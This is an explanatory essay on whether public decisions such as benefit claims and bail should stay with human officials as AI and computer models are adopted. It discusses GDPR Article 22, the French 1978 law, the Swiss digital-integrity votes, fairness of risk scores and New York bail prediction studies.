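# Keeping government decisions human while using AI and computer models

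## What it means for a government decision to be human

Public authorities decide huge numbers of individual cases, including who receives a pension, who may build an extension, how much tax someone owes and who waits for trial in jail. For a long time, an official decided each case by reading a file. Computers have since taken over parts of the work, first arithmetic and record-keeping, then sorting cases and estimating what a person is likely to do, and now writing the decision itself. Some decisions are *automated decisions*, which take effect without any person having considered the case. Others are *AI-assisted decisions*, in which a person decides with a machine's score, recommendation or draft available.

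Many people, and a number of legislatures, want some government decisions to stay with people. A *human reserve* is the set of public decisions that the law keeps for people even where a machine could make them. Until recently, people could often justify such a reserve just by pointing out that software could not make sense of a surgeon's report or a claimant's letter. In 2026, AI does much of the skilled work of an office, including reading files and drafting, so anyone who wants an official to make a decision needs a reason other than the machine's inability to do it.

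It also helps to know what one is asking for, since "a human decision" can describe very different ways of running an office.

### One claim, six arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old roofer named Doyle has hurt his back and claims a disability benefit. He qualifies under the statute if he paid contributions in five of the past ten years and the injury will keep him from any suitable work for at least twelve months. A table in the statute fixes the weekly payment. Doyle filed his claim four months late, but the official may backdate the payment if she thinks that is fair.

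In the oldest arrangement, the official decides alone. She reads the surgeon's report, talks to Doyle, perhaps calls the surgeon, then makes her decision and writes down her reasons. If Doyle loses and wants to know why, she is the one person who can tell him.

She might also have projections from the department's model of the regional labour market, which show very few desk jobs in Doyle's district over the coming year. These figures describe the district as a whole, so she still has to work out what they mean for Doyle, a roofer with a bad back who left school at sixteen.

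A *risk score* estimates how likely an outcome is for a particular person, in this case Doyle. Software compares his age, trade and diagnosis with thousands of old claims and gives him a 70 percent chance of being back at work within the year. That number alone doesn't decide his claim. The statute's test is whether the injury will keep him from work, and somebody has to decide whether a 30 percent chance that it will is enough to meet that test.

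When a system recommends an outcome, somebody has already chosen the rule behind the recommendation. In a benefits case, for example, the department has set a cut-off at 60 percent, so the official's screen shows the word "refuse". She can still award the benefit, but she then has to disagree with the recommendation and may have to explain why to her supervisor, while she can agree with it without explaining anything.

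In the next arrangement, the system drafts the decision and the official signs it. The system picks out the relevant passages of the file and produces a two-page refusal, with reasons, in the department's usual style. Doyle receives the same letter whether the official went back to the surgeon's report before signing or read only the draft.

Finally, the system decides the claim and the letter goes out overnight. A person looks at the claim only if Doyle appeals, so nobody looks at it if he is too ill to appeal or does not know he can.

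*Reserva de humanidad y administraciones públicas*, a set of slides by Pedraza Córdoba on Spanish public law, uses a similar scale with only three levels: the machine's output is one element of the official's judgment, a recommendation, or the decision itself, with a person available on appeal. The slides treat human intervention as a continuum and conclude that a legal system should specify its purpose and the stage at which it happens. That seems right, because almost any of these offices could satisfy a statute that requires only "human involvement" in Doyle's claim, including, on a generous reading, the one where he has to appeal before he meets anybody.

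### Three meanings of "fully human"

A minister who promises Doyle a fully human decision might mean that no machine plays any part in it. Read literally, that would require the official to work alone and on paper, without Doyle's contribution record, which is in a database, or the scan of his spine, which a machine produced. Hardly anyone wants this for benefit claims. Pedraza Córdoba's version of the human reserve is more practical. The authority uses no systems in the process of deciding, but may use them elsewhere.

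She might instead mean that no machine output appears among the reasons. The official could still use a computer to store and search the file and to type the letter, but she could not base her conclusion on anything the machine worked out. That rules out the score, the recommendation and the draft. On a strict reading it also rules out the labour-market figures, and perhaps the automatic adding-up of Doyle's contributions, so a usable rule has to specify which outputs count. The rule would also be hard to enforce. An official who has seen "70 percent" cannot forget it but can easily leave it out of her letter, so the rule would have to keep the score off her screen.

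Or the minister might mean that a person makes the final choice. This would allow computers to provide background figures, scores, recommendations and drafts, and would forbid only automated decisions. Doyle's right of appeal would not make an automated decision human in this sense, because no person makes a choice unless he complains.

| Arrangement | No machine anywhere | No machine output among the reasons | A person makes the final choice |
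|---|---|---|---|
| Official decides alone | Permits, if she works on paper | Permits | Permits |
| Model supplies background figures | Forbids | Forbids on a strict reading | Permits |
| System gives a risk score | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| System recommends an outcome | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| System drafts, official signs | Forbids | Forbids | Permits, if she assesses the draft |
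| System decides, person hears appeals | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

The condition attached to the drafted letter matters a good deal. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) addressed the same problem in an older European rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read very strictly, the rule would cover no decisions, because people write the programs. Bygrave therefore proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated when no person exercises real influence on the outcome. This includes a decision that formally belongs to an official but that nobody actively assessed before it became final. On that reading, if an official signs Doyle's refusal without weighing it, the decision is still automated. British law on officials who rely on AI addresses how much weighing is enough.

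None of the three meanings guarantees that Doyle gets much attention. An official who works on paper and clears eighty claims a day by habit meets all three. A colleague who checks the machine's draft against the medical evidence, finds a mistake and rewrites the letter meets only the third.

### Kinds of system, kinds of decision

The machines in Doyle's case differ in ways that affect how anyone could challenge them.

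The contribution check is a *rule-based system*, software that applies rules written by people. If the record shows five years out of ten, the claim passes. Anyone with access can read the rule and find an error in it, though an error will affect every claimant at once. The risk score comes from a *learned system*, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data. So does the drafted letter, because today's language models are also learned systems. Nobody wrote a rule that gives a 52-year-old roofer a score of 70 percent. The department can test how often such scores are right, but it may not be able to tell Doyle why he got his.

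The labour-market projection comes from a *simulation model*, which calculates what would follow from stated assumptions, such as how many jobs the district would lose if two warehouses closed and nothing replaced them. Disputing the projection means disputing those assumptions. Even if the calculation is correct, the district may lose more or fewer jobs than projected.

The decisions also differ in how much choice they leave the official. Once the facts are known, the statute fixes Doyle's weekly sum, which lawyers call a *bound decision*. Backdating is a matter of *discretion*, the freedom the law gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes, so she may pay the four months or not. German and Finnish laws that allow automation only where officials have no choice rely on this distinction.

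A bound decision can be difficult. Whether Doyle's injury will keep him from suitable work for twelve months is legally a bound question, because the official must pay if the answer is yes. Yet two careful doctors could disagree about the answer, and someone has to interpret the word "suitable". Backdating is discretionary, but deciding on it may take only thirty seconds. The distinction between bound and discretionary decisions concerns who has the right to choose. It is a poor guide to how much judgment the work takes or whether a machine would do it well.

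Even a rule that looks mechanical may not fit every case. Suppose Doyle spent three of the ten years abroad nursing his father, and the statute does not cover such gaps. Pedraza Córdoba derives from the Spanish constitution a right to an administrative decision that takes account of a person's singular situation where that situation prevents a rule from being applied automatically. In practice, an automated office can respect this right only if a person or a system notices that the situation is singular.

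Deciding Doyle's case is different from making the general rule that governs it. Somebody chose the 60 percent cut-off, probably once, at a meeting, and that choice determines the outcome of more claims than any official ever will. People can write and debate a rule that a machine then applies to Doyle without human review. An official can also consider Doyle's case carefully under a rule that its makers took directly from a model's output. A law that protects only the individual decision doesn't cover how the rule was made in the second case.

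Bygrave comes close to this point when asking whether software can make a "decision" at all, since the word suggests a mental act. One answer is that the software's logic is close enough to thinking for legal purposes. The other is that the person responsible for programming the system is the human decision-maker. Under the second answer, Doyle can hold someone responsible for the rule, but only someone who has never heard about his back.

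### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the first legislation on automated decisions to SAFARI, a project by the French government to link the records it held on every citizen through a single identifier. A news report about the project caused a scandal, which led to the data protection law of January 1978. The government's draft restricted automated decisions in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the restriction to private bodies.

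The law covered decisions "involving an appraisal of human conduct", in the words of the French Ministry of Justice's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), an approved English translation. The final French text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), forbids courts to base a decision on any automated processing that yields a profile of the person or their personality, but forbids administrative and private decisions only from having such processing as their sole (*seul*) basis.

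So the statute contained two of the three meanings. Judges had to keep machine output out of their reasons, at least when it profiled someone. Officials could use a profile if something else also supported the decision, which in practice meant a person's own assessment. Both rules were narrow. Even a judge could have used labour-market figures, because they profile nobody, and neither rule covered a program that adds up Doyle's contributions, because that involves no assessment of conduct. The law also gave everyone the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

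According to Djeffal, the parliamentary report's drafters had already read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", though they admitted that human decisions are fallible. They also worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where someone has to interpret the law.

A 1995 European directive extended a version of the rule to every member state. The European Commission justified it by warning that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Researchers now call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The justification is odd because the rule covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, while the Commission described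 a person who still makes the decision. Bygrave's reading of "solely" partly resolves this mismatch.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), replaced the directive. Its Article 22 gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A benefits office will normally rely on the exception for laws, which leaves the choice of safeguards to the authorising law, so whether Doyle can insist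 on human intervention depends largely on what his own parliament has enacted.

The European Parliament had wanted a stronger rule. Its draft, which Djeffal quotes, said that significant decisions could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. That wording might have covered Doyle's recommendation and his drafted letter, but the final compromise kept only "solely". Lawyers have since disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition, which binds an authority from the start, or a right that applies only when someone invokes it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Europe's data protection authorities took it for a prohibition and insisted that human involvement be more than "a token review". In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the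 bank that receives it draws strongly on it. If Doyle's officials nearly always followed the score, a court might treat his 70 percent the same way, even though a person signed the letter.

Article 22 may still change. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that a Commission proposal would turn it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first draft compromise left that change out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their joint position on the wider package on 21 October 2026.

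French law has changed a great deal since 1978. Lanna (2026), in *France*, explains that it used to forbid fully automated administrative decisions and now allows them on three conditions. First, the authority must explain the processing fully. Second, it must use no sensitive data. Third, it must keep full control of the system and be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked. Software already calculates French family allowances. A contribution check built from written rules could meet all three conditions, but a learned system would struggle with the third. Fully automating the decision on Doyle's whole claim would fail the second, because the claim depends on his health, which the GDPR counts as sensitive data. Article 22 is slightly more permissive, since it lets automated decisions use such data with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial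 public interest, if suitable safeguards are in place.

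## Swiss votes on a right not to be judged by a machine

Swiss voters have had a direct say on automated decisions, unlike voters elsewhere in Europe, where legislators wrote the French and European rules. Each of Switzerland's 26 cantons has its own constitution, and any change to it needs a majority in a popular vote. Between 2023 and 2025, three cantons voted on adding a right to "digital integrity" to the older rights to physical and mental integrity. Geneva and Neuchâtel adopted it by huge majorities. Zurich's version, which included a right not to be judged by a machine, lost by nearly three to one.

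### Geneva and Neuchâtel

Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, came up with the idea of digital integrity more than a decade ago. Someone whose data an organisation has misused often can't show a court exactly how. Roussel wants people to have digital rights because they are persons rather than because they own data, so that they could bring claims for harm to themselves. He argued in Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* that this would reverse the burden of proof.

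Geneva's voters approved adding Article 21A to the cantonal constitution in June 2023, with over 90 percent in favour. The article, set out in Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022), names four rights: protection against abusive processing of one's data, security in the digital space, an offline life, and being forgotten. It also limits the processing of personal data abroad and commits the canton to promoting digital inclusion, but no clause deals with decisions by machines.

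Neuchâtel followed on 24 November 2024. Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel's *Rapport d'information du Conseil d'État au Grand Conseil* (2024) records 40,817 votes in favour and 3,789 against, or 91.5 percent in favour, on a turnout of 32.8 percent. According to the voters' booklet, Canton de Neuchâtel's *Votation cantonale 24.11.2024* (2024), the government and eight parties, from the far left to the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), recommended a yes. The Liberals gave no recommendation, and only the small Federal Democratic Union recommended a no.

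Neither canton's text would clearly help Doyle, the roofer with the bad back, if software refused his claim overnight. The right to an offline life prevents public services from becoming wholly digital, so he could take a paper form to a counter, but a clerk could then scan it and leave the decision to the software. His lawyer might argue that an automated refusal still harms his digital integrity, since Geneva's list of four rights is open-ended. Voters were not asked about that in 2023, but Alexander Barclay, the canton's delegate for digital policy, told Swissinfo that the right will evolve as judges interpret it.

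### Zurich's initiative and the milder alternative

In Zurich, the Pirate Party collected well over the 6,000 signatures it needed and submitted them on 21 August 2024. Its initiative demanded a basic right to digital integrity and derived six more rights from it. People would have the right to be forgotten, to live offline, to information security, and to protection against the use of their data without consent. They would also have the right not to be monitored, measured and analysed, and the right "not to be judged by a machine". The full wording is in Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), a committee report to the cantonal parliament.

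The German verb in the clause about machines, *beurteilen*, can mean to judge or to assess. Software that gives Doyle a 70 percent chance of returning to work has assessed him, even if an official then decides his claim. If the clause covered such assessments, officials could not have based their decisions on risk scores or recommendations. If a machine judges someone only when it makes the decision, the clause would have forbidden only automated decisions. Parliament would have had to choose a reading, because the campaigners had submitted a general proposal, a form of initiative in which parliament drafts the constitutional article after the vote.

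The cantonal government opposed the initiative. The committee unanimously agreed, saying that it sympathised with the aim but that the rights went too far "in their absoluteness". Jacqueline Fehr, the minister responsible, argued in parliament on 12 May 2025 that making law means weighing interests against one another, and that an absolute right leaves no room for this (Kantonsrat Zürich, minutes of the debate, 2025). Under an absolute right to be forgotten, she said, the state would have had no files from which to reconstruct the history of people it once forced into institutions. An absolute right to an offline life might oblige the university to offer enrolment, lectures and exams without the internet. Isabel Garcia, a Liberal, said the same two rights were impossible to fulfil in 2025.

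Those are good objections to the two clauses. Nobody in the debate gave a comparable example against the right not to be judged by a machine. The closest was Garcia's warning that the canton would have to restrict or dismantle automatic processes already in use, at very high cost. Nicola Yuste, a Social Democrat, said in the same sitting that, as far as was known, no opaque algorithm alone decided anything about people's lives in Zurich. Both could be right if Zurich's existing automation consists of simple written rules. In that case, parliament could have avoided most of the expense by drafting a clause that covered only machine-learning systems.

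The committee instead put forward a counter-proposal, by eight votes to seven, that kept the right about machines in a much weaker form. Decisions that restrict constitutional rights, such as detention orders, were "as a rule" to come from "a natural person and not exclusively" from an algorithm. This required only that a person make the final choice, and "as a rule" allowed exceptions. Doyle's refusal might not be covered, because his claim rests on an ordinary statute rather than a constitutional right.

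Supporters of the counter-proposal wanted different things from it. Benjamin Krähenmann, a Green, said a human should "always" make the final decision because nobody can follow how algorithmic systems reach their results. The text, however, allowed exceptions. Gabriel Mäder of the Green Liberals expected such systems to bring large efficiency gains. He recalled that in 2021 the government had listed child protection, child maintenance and criminal prosecution among the areas where AI had great potential, and he wanted regular quality checks so that the canton could use it there.

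Parliament adopted the counter-proposal by 100 votes to 75 and rejected the initiative by 170 to 5. Voters rejected both on 30 November 2025. The University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025), a digest of the day's cantonal votes, gives the percentages. On 17 December, the cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) declared the rejections final in *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025).

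| Vote | What the text provided on decisions by machines | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, June 2023 | Nothing | Over 90% |
| Neuchâtel, November 2024 | Nothing | 91.5% |
| Zurich initiative, November 2025 | A right not to be judged by a machine | 25.4% |
| Zurich counter-proposal, November 2025 | A person decides, as a rule, where constitutional rights are at stake | 44.4% |

The evidence doesn't support reading the table as a verdict on human government, or concluding that the yes vote fell because a text mentioned machines. Zurich's government recommended a no to both proposals, while Neuchâtel's had recommended a yes. The SVP backed digital integrity in Neuchâtel but opposed it in Zurich, where it argued that the matter belonged to the federal level. A Zurich voter who wanted human judges might have voted no because of online exams, and another might have voted yes out of dislike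 for street cameras. Politicians also misjudged the mood. Krähenmann predicted a crushing defeat for the opponents, and Tina Deplazes of the Centre party was confident that a majority would support the cause.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can ask separately about issues that a ballot combines. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 adults in June 2025 on what role AI should play in various tasks. Around 70 percent would give it at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, while around 60 percent thought it should have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Support for using AI in government therefore seems to have depended on the task.

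The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025) surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain for *How Do People Feel About AI?* Laws and regulation would make 72 percent of them more comfortable with AI, and about two thirds said the same of procedures for appealing against an AI's decision. Only 18 percent had heard that AI could assess who is eligible for welfare benefits, so most answers about that use were first impressions.

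Neither survey asked how many extra mistakes or how much extra delay people would accept in exchange for a human decision, although a human reserve involves that trade-off. People who prefer a human official when the choice seems to have no drawbacks might change their minds once they knew what the drawbacks were. The desire for appeals is more informative, because it suggests that many people would accept a machine's decision if they could get someone to reconsider it.

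### Reasons to choose human government

The simplest argument for reserving some government decisions for humans is that a people may choose how it is governed, even where another method would work better. On the day Zurich rejected the digital integrity proposal, the same voters decided who may set speed limits on main roads and how much the canton should contribute to health insurance subsidies. A panel of engineers and economists might have chosen more wisely, but few people would say it should have decided, because voters have authority over their canton whether or not they are the best judges of traffic. Someone who accepts this about roads can hardly object in principle if voters pay for a slower benefits office because they want it staffed by people.

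This argument from self-rule establishes who may choose, and it would equally justify a vote for full automation. If parliament writes the rule about Doyle's contributions and software applies it exactly, voters get the rule their representatives chose, which they don't get from an official who acts on private ideas about malingering roofers. Self-rule may therefore favour the machine for a bound decision with clear facts. It favours the official more when the machine is a learned system, because parliament never debated the pattern in old claims that produced Doyle's score.

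Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer a different defence of human judgment in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They expect machines to become more accurate than people, and look for a reason to keep human judgment that would still hold. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be tried under the same law. A machine faces no such prospect, so they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

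The argument fits juries very well, but it's weaker for the salaried officials who make most public decisions. Doyle's official could hurt her own back, so their roles could in some sense reverse. But a Swiss citizen who decides residence permits will never need one in Switzerland, and a judge who sets bail has little reason to expect a night in jail. These officials are liable in principle, since everyone is subject to the law, but that kind of liability does little to shape how anybody judges. If exposure is what counts, it may matter more when people write the rule than when they apply it. A legislator who might one day claim a disability benefit has a reason to care where the department sets the cut-off, whoever or whatever applies it.

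People also want a human to hear them out because a human can grasp their situation. Waldron (2008) argues in *The Concept and the Rule of Law* that applying a law to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dangerous animal or a derelict house, because a person has a point of view that those conducting a legal hearing must consider. Doyle may want to explain that he tried a desk job for a month and couldn't sit through the mornings. On this view, he has a claim to a hearing even if his explanation changes nothing.

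Psychologists have found that people do value this. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), students worked towards goals that an experimenter set. Those who could give their opinion only after the experimenter had announced the goals still rated the procedure as fairer than those who couldn't give one at all. They couldn't change the goals by then, so influence can't explain the difference.

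It is less clear whether the listener has to be human. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave members of the public descriptions of legal proceedings before either a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human judge's proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Part of what people find lacking in a machine seems to be a chance to speak and a decision they can understand, which many offices staffed by people don't provide either.

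A defender of recognition can answer that these experiments measure the feeling of being heard, which a patient, courteous program might produce in people whom nobody has heard. That worry is serious, and it supports a right to talk with a competent person before the decision becomes final. It doesn't show that a person must make every decision, since a human signature on Doyle's refusal would give him no recognition if the official had never spoken to him or read his letter.

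The last argument concerns the office more than the claimant. Officials who stop deciding cases may lose the ability to do so, and then they can't take over when the software fails, notice that it has gone wrong, or tell parliament that a rule is working badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in factories and on flight decks, where automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult situations but takes away the daily practice that would prepare them.

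Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres adopted AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations done without AI. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from deciding a benefit claim. But the decline appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

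An office can protect itself against this kind of loss without deciding everything by hand. Imagine that Doyle's department handles 100,000 claims a year. Ten officials who each decide five claims a day for 200 days would decide 10,000 of them. If the department picked those claims at random and hid the software's output from the officials, it would keep ten people in practice and get an independent check on the other 90,000 results. Preserving officials' ability to decide claims is therefore the most practical reason for keeping a human reserve, and the one that requires the fewest people.

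### The case for the better decision

Some legal scholars disagree, and think that governments owe people good decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none of them supports a general one. The first is accuracy, but people also make errors, and across a whole population they may make more than machines do. The second is the interest in taking part and receiving reasons, but many human decisions offer neither, and designers can build both into an automated procedure to some degree. The third is the complaint that machines treat people as members of categories, but officials also do this whenever they rely on experience. The fourth is harm to people other than the person whose case is being decided, which Huq doesn't think applies widely enough to justify a general rule.

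Huq would base the limits of automation on what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a person could enforce in court and which would also cover due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches actual outcomes, so that about 70 percent of claimants with a score of 70 percent return to work. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if 60 percent of all claimants return to work, software that gives everyone a score of 60 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling claimants apart. That is presumably one reason why Huq's right covers more than calibration.

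A harder problem is that a calibrated score can treat groups differently. Suppose the software sorts claimants into "likely to return", of whom 80 percent do return, and "unlikely to return", of whom 20 percent do. The score is equally well calibrated for younger and older claimants, because these figures hold for both. The department refuses everyone in the "likely" class, which contains 50 out of 100 younger claimants and 20 out of 100 older ones. Fifty of the younger claimants will stay unable to work, and the department refuses ten of them, or 20 percent. Among the older claimants, 68 will stay unable to work, and the department refuses four, or 6 percent. A younger person who can't work is therefore over three times as likely to be refused the benefit.

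The department could move the cut-off for one group, but it would then treat people with the same chance of recovery differently because of their age. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, an imperfect score generally can't be equally calibrated for both groups and also make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more before a court can enforce Huq's right, and a legislature is the obvious body to do it. So a right to a well-calibrated decision can replace the human official in Doyle's case, but people still have to decide what counts as well calibrated.

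Cary Coglianese, a scholar of administrative law, argues for a "right to a better decision". In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai describe human decision-making as itself an algorithm, with well-known faults such as fatigue, prejudice and inconsistency. An agency considering automation should therefore compare the machine with its present staff rather than with an ideal official. In *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights* (2022), Coglianese and Hefter note that courts and the public first distrusted DNA analysis, breathalysers and radar speed detectors, and later came to demand them. They think today's calls for a right to be free of algorithms could turn into calls for a right to have them used.

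The comparison with existing staff is surely the correct one, and it would have improved Zurich's debate, where no speaker gave an error rate for any office in the canton or for any system that might replace it. The historical examples prove less, because a laboratory can check a breathalyser or a radar gun against a known alcohol level or speed. No similar check exists for whether a job is "suitable" for Doyle, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about which decision is better.

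Woods (2022) suspects that much of the resistance is bias. *Robophobia* lists situations where people tolerate great risks from one another but almost none from machines, on the roads and in hospitals, courts and armies. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, where Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. On Woods's view, a majority that votes for human government may be expressing a prejudice that will harm other people.

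The bias isn't universal, though. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. And a preference for a human official is a bias only if it rests on a mistake, such as wrongly believing that officials make fewer errors. Someone who knows the error rates and still wants an official she can question has made a choice that more information won't correct. Giving people the error rates before they vote could show which kind of preference they hold.

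Lobel (2023) goes furthest in *The Law of AI for Good*, arguing that lawmakers who protect human decision-making should also recognise opposing rights and duties, including a right to an automated decision with no human in the loop. In effect, this is a duty to automate where a machine has proved better. The argument is persuasive for a benefits office. If the department has tested a system and knows that its own staff wrongly refuse more people, it can't treat the human procedure as a neutral default, because each month it keeps that procedure, it wrongly refuses some people the system would have approved.

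Under a duty of this kind, someone must establish that the machine is better on the office's own cases and for each group of claimants, and must keep checking as the cases change. An office that has automated everything will have trouble doing this because it no longer produces independent human decisions to compare with the machine's. Even a government that fully accepted Lobel's duty would therefore have reason to keep some officials deciding a sample of claims.

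### Who bears the cost

The hardest objection to a human reserve is that it can harm people who didn't choose it. Suppose officials in Doyle's department wrongly refuse six of every hundred people who qualify, while a tested system would wrongly refuse three. Studies of New York bail decisions try to measure such differences in practice. Among 10,000 people who qualify, keeping the decision human would wrongly deny the benefit to 300 more. Self-rule means that people accept the consequences of their own choices, but these 300 may have voted against the reserve, and some of them may have had no vote.

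The Swiss votes show how wide that gap can be. In Neuchâtel, fewer than a third of registered voters voted yes. A larger difficulty is that most cantons give no vote to foreign residents, who depend on public offices for permits as well as benefits. Citizens who reserve immigration decisions for human officials will never be subject to those officials' mistakes themselves. On the day of Zurich's ballot, 65 percent of voters in the canton of Vaud refused cantonal political rights to foreigners who had lived in Switzerland for ten years or more, the University of Fribourg reports. In 2013, 75 percent of Zurich's voters had rejected a plan to let municipalities give foreigners the vote.

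A majority must sometimes be allowed to impose a risk on people who disagree. Every speed limit does so, and some of the people it puts at risk are children. But most voters both drive and cross the road, so they share the danger as well as the convenience, while few people who would vote for human bail judges expect to need bail. The state's role also differs, because on the roads it tolerates a risk that drivers create, while in a jail or a benefits office it does the harm itself, to a person whose legal right it had a duty to determine correctly.

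These differences give a rough guide to what a majority may impose. It may tax itself to employ more officials. Zurich's government warned that the initiative would require a parallel structure in the administration, and voters were free to decide whether that was worth the money. A majority may also accept some delay, so long as people in need get provisional payments while they wait. It has a much weaker case for leaving people in jail, or without a benefit that the law grants them, when it knows of a tested method that would have spared many of them. If it insists on a human decision in such cases, it should at least provide a quick appeal and compensate people whom officials wrongly jail or refuse a benefit.

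A law could often shift the burden of mistakes from claimants to taxpayers by letting software grant claims on its own but requiring a person for every refusal. The department would then wrongly refuse someone only if the software and the official both made the mistake, so the number of wrongful refusals would be no higher than the software's 300, and lower if officials caught some. Taxpayers would share the cost of some additional payments to people who don't qualify. The officials would have to examine each file properly, since a person who sees only the claims that the software would refuse may come to expect refusals.

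The same arrangement works less well for bail. If a defendant goes free whenever either the judge or the software favours release, fewer people are jailed unnecessarily, but the additional mistakes are crimes by people who would otherwise have been in custody. The harm falls on the victims, who, like the defendants, are not a cross-section of the voters. A majority can therefore bear the burden of reserving decisions for humans itself much more easily when those decisions concern money than when they concern liberty.

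### A ban or a right to ask

Opponents in Zurich attacked the initiative as a general ban on automated decisions and AI, according to the University of Fribourg. But it was worded as a right, which a person can usually decline to use. Under a ban, Doyle gets an official whether he wants one or not, and if officials make more mistakes, he bears the extra risk for the sake of other people's principles. If he instead has a right to ask for an official, he can look at the error rates and choose. He may prefer the machine because it is quicker, or because he distrusts the local office, which has known his family for years.

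The right to ask therefore seems better than the ban for a decision that mainly affects the person concerned. It answers the objection about the 300, because anyone who takes the greater risk of a wrongful refusal has chosen to. It also serves recognition well, since the people who most want a hearing can have one.

The right to a human official has its own weaknesses. Claimants who are ill, confused or unused to dealing with offices are the least likely to invoke it, and they may have the most unusual cases. Their silence can't count as a choice unless the office has told them plainly, before the decision, that they can have a person decide. The right also loses most of its value if using it leaves people worse off. The Zurich initiative would have let people use public services offline without any disadvantage, and this right needs the same condition. If the machine's decision comes tonight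 and the official's takes nine months, a claimant who can't pay the rent has no real choice. Requests may also become rarer as people get used to the machine, so they won't reliably keep officials in practice. The law would have to require the random sample of human decisions separately.

Criminal courts have long experience with a right of this kind. A defendant in a US federal court has a right to a jury, the best example of role-reversible judgment, and can choose to be tried by a judge alone only if the prosecution consents and the court approves. The public also has an interest in the verdict, and a defendant with a free choice would pick whichever tribunal looked more lenient. Bail and child protection raise the same problem, since a defendant or parent would have good reason to pick the more favourable decision-maker, and a victim or child might suffer as a result. In such cases parliament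 has to choose for everyone whether a person or a machine decides, and it needs reliable figures on the mistakes each makes.

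## New York bail decisions and the cost of human judgment

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides where the defendant will wait while the case goes through the courts. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, set bail, or order jail. Because the defendant hasn't been convicted, the decision can't serve as a punishment, and it depends largely on what the defendant would do if released. Between 2008 and 2013, the years that researchers have studied most closely, the risk of failing to appear in court was the only legal ground for the decision in non-felony cases, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's 2017 policy digest *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

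A machine can compete with judges at estimating risk, but somebody also has to choose a cut-off, as in Doyle's benefit claim. Two judges who agree about how risky every defendant is may still disagree about how much risk justifies jail, because they weigh a person's liberty against a missed hearing differently.

### What the 2018 study estimated

The digest summarises a study of the same title, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York's judges with a machine-learning system. Police made about 1.46 million arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013, and judges had to decide whether to release the defendant in 758,027 of those cases. The researchers trained the system on the records of released defendants, since only those records show who came back to court. It sorted defendants by a long series of questions, such as how old they were and how many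 prior arrests they had, and gave each a risk score. It did not use race or ethnicity as inputs.

The researchers then simulated a court that jailed people strictly in order of their scores. If this court jailed as many people as the judges had, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance. Calling this a reduction in crime is misleading. The bureau's digest gives a smaller reduction, 11.1 percent, for other types of crime. If the simulated court instead allowed as much crime as the judges had, it could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people.

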